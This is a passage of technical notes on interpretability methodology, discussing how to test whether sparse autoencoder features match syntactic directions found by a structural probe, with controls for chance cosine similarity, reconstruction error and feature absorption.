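Before comparing directions, one should run the probe on the SAE's reconstructions and rebuild the trees. If UUAS drops sharply, the SAE has left much of the syntax in its reconstruction error. This could happen because the probe matrix B can greatly magnify directions that account for little of the activations' variance, and SAE training gives those directions little weight.

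The cosines need a control for chance. In a probe with 64 dimensions, the best match for a branch among 24,576 random directions has a cosine of about 0.48. A node feature at depth 4 should have a cosine of 0.5, so it would be hard to distinguish from a chance match. Researchers would have to choose the matching feature on one set of sentences and measure its cosine on another. The last row of the table is a better test because it compares firing patterns with the parse and doesn't depend on B. That test should also allow for features tied to a word's position in the sentence.

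If the SAE had node features, the network could still have separate directions for the branches, since absorption would produce the same result. Training a second dictionary on the differences between dependents and their heads, much as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest, would help to settle this. Under the ancestor code, these differences contain no nested pair to merge, so sparsity no longer favours absorption. But this requires knowing each word's head, so the second dictionary, like the probe, would depend on parsed sentences.
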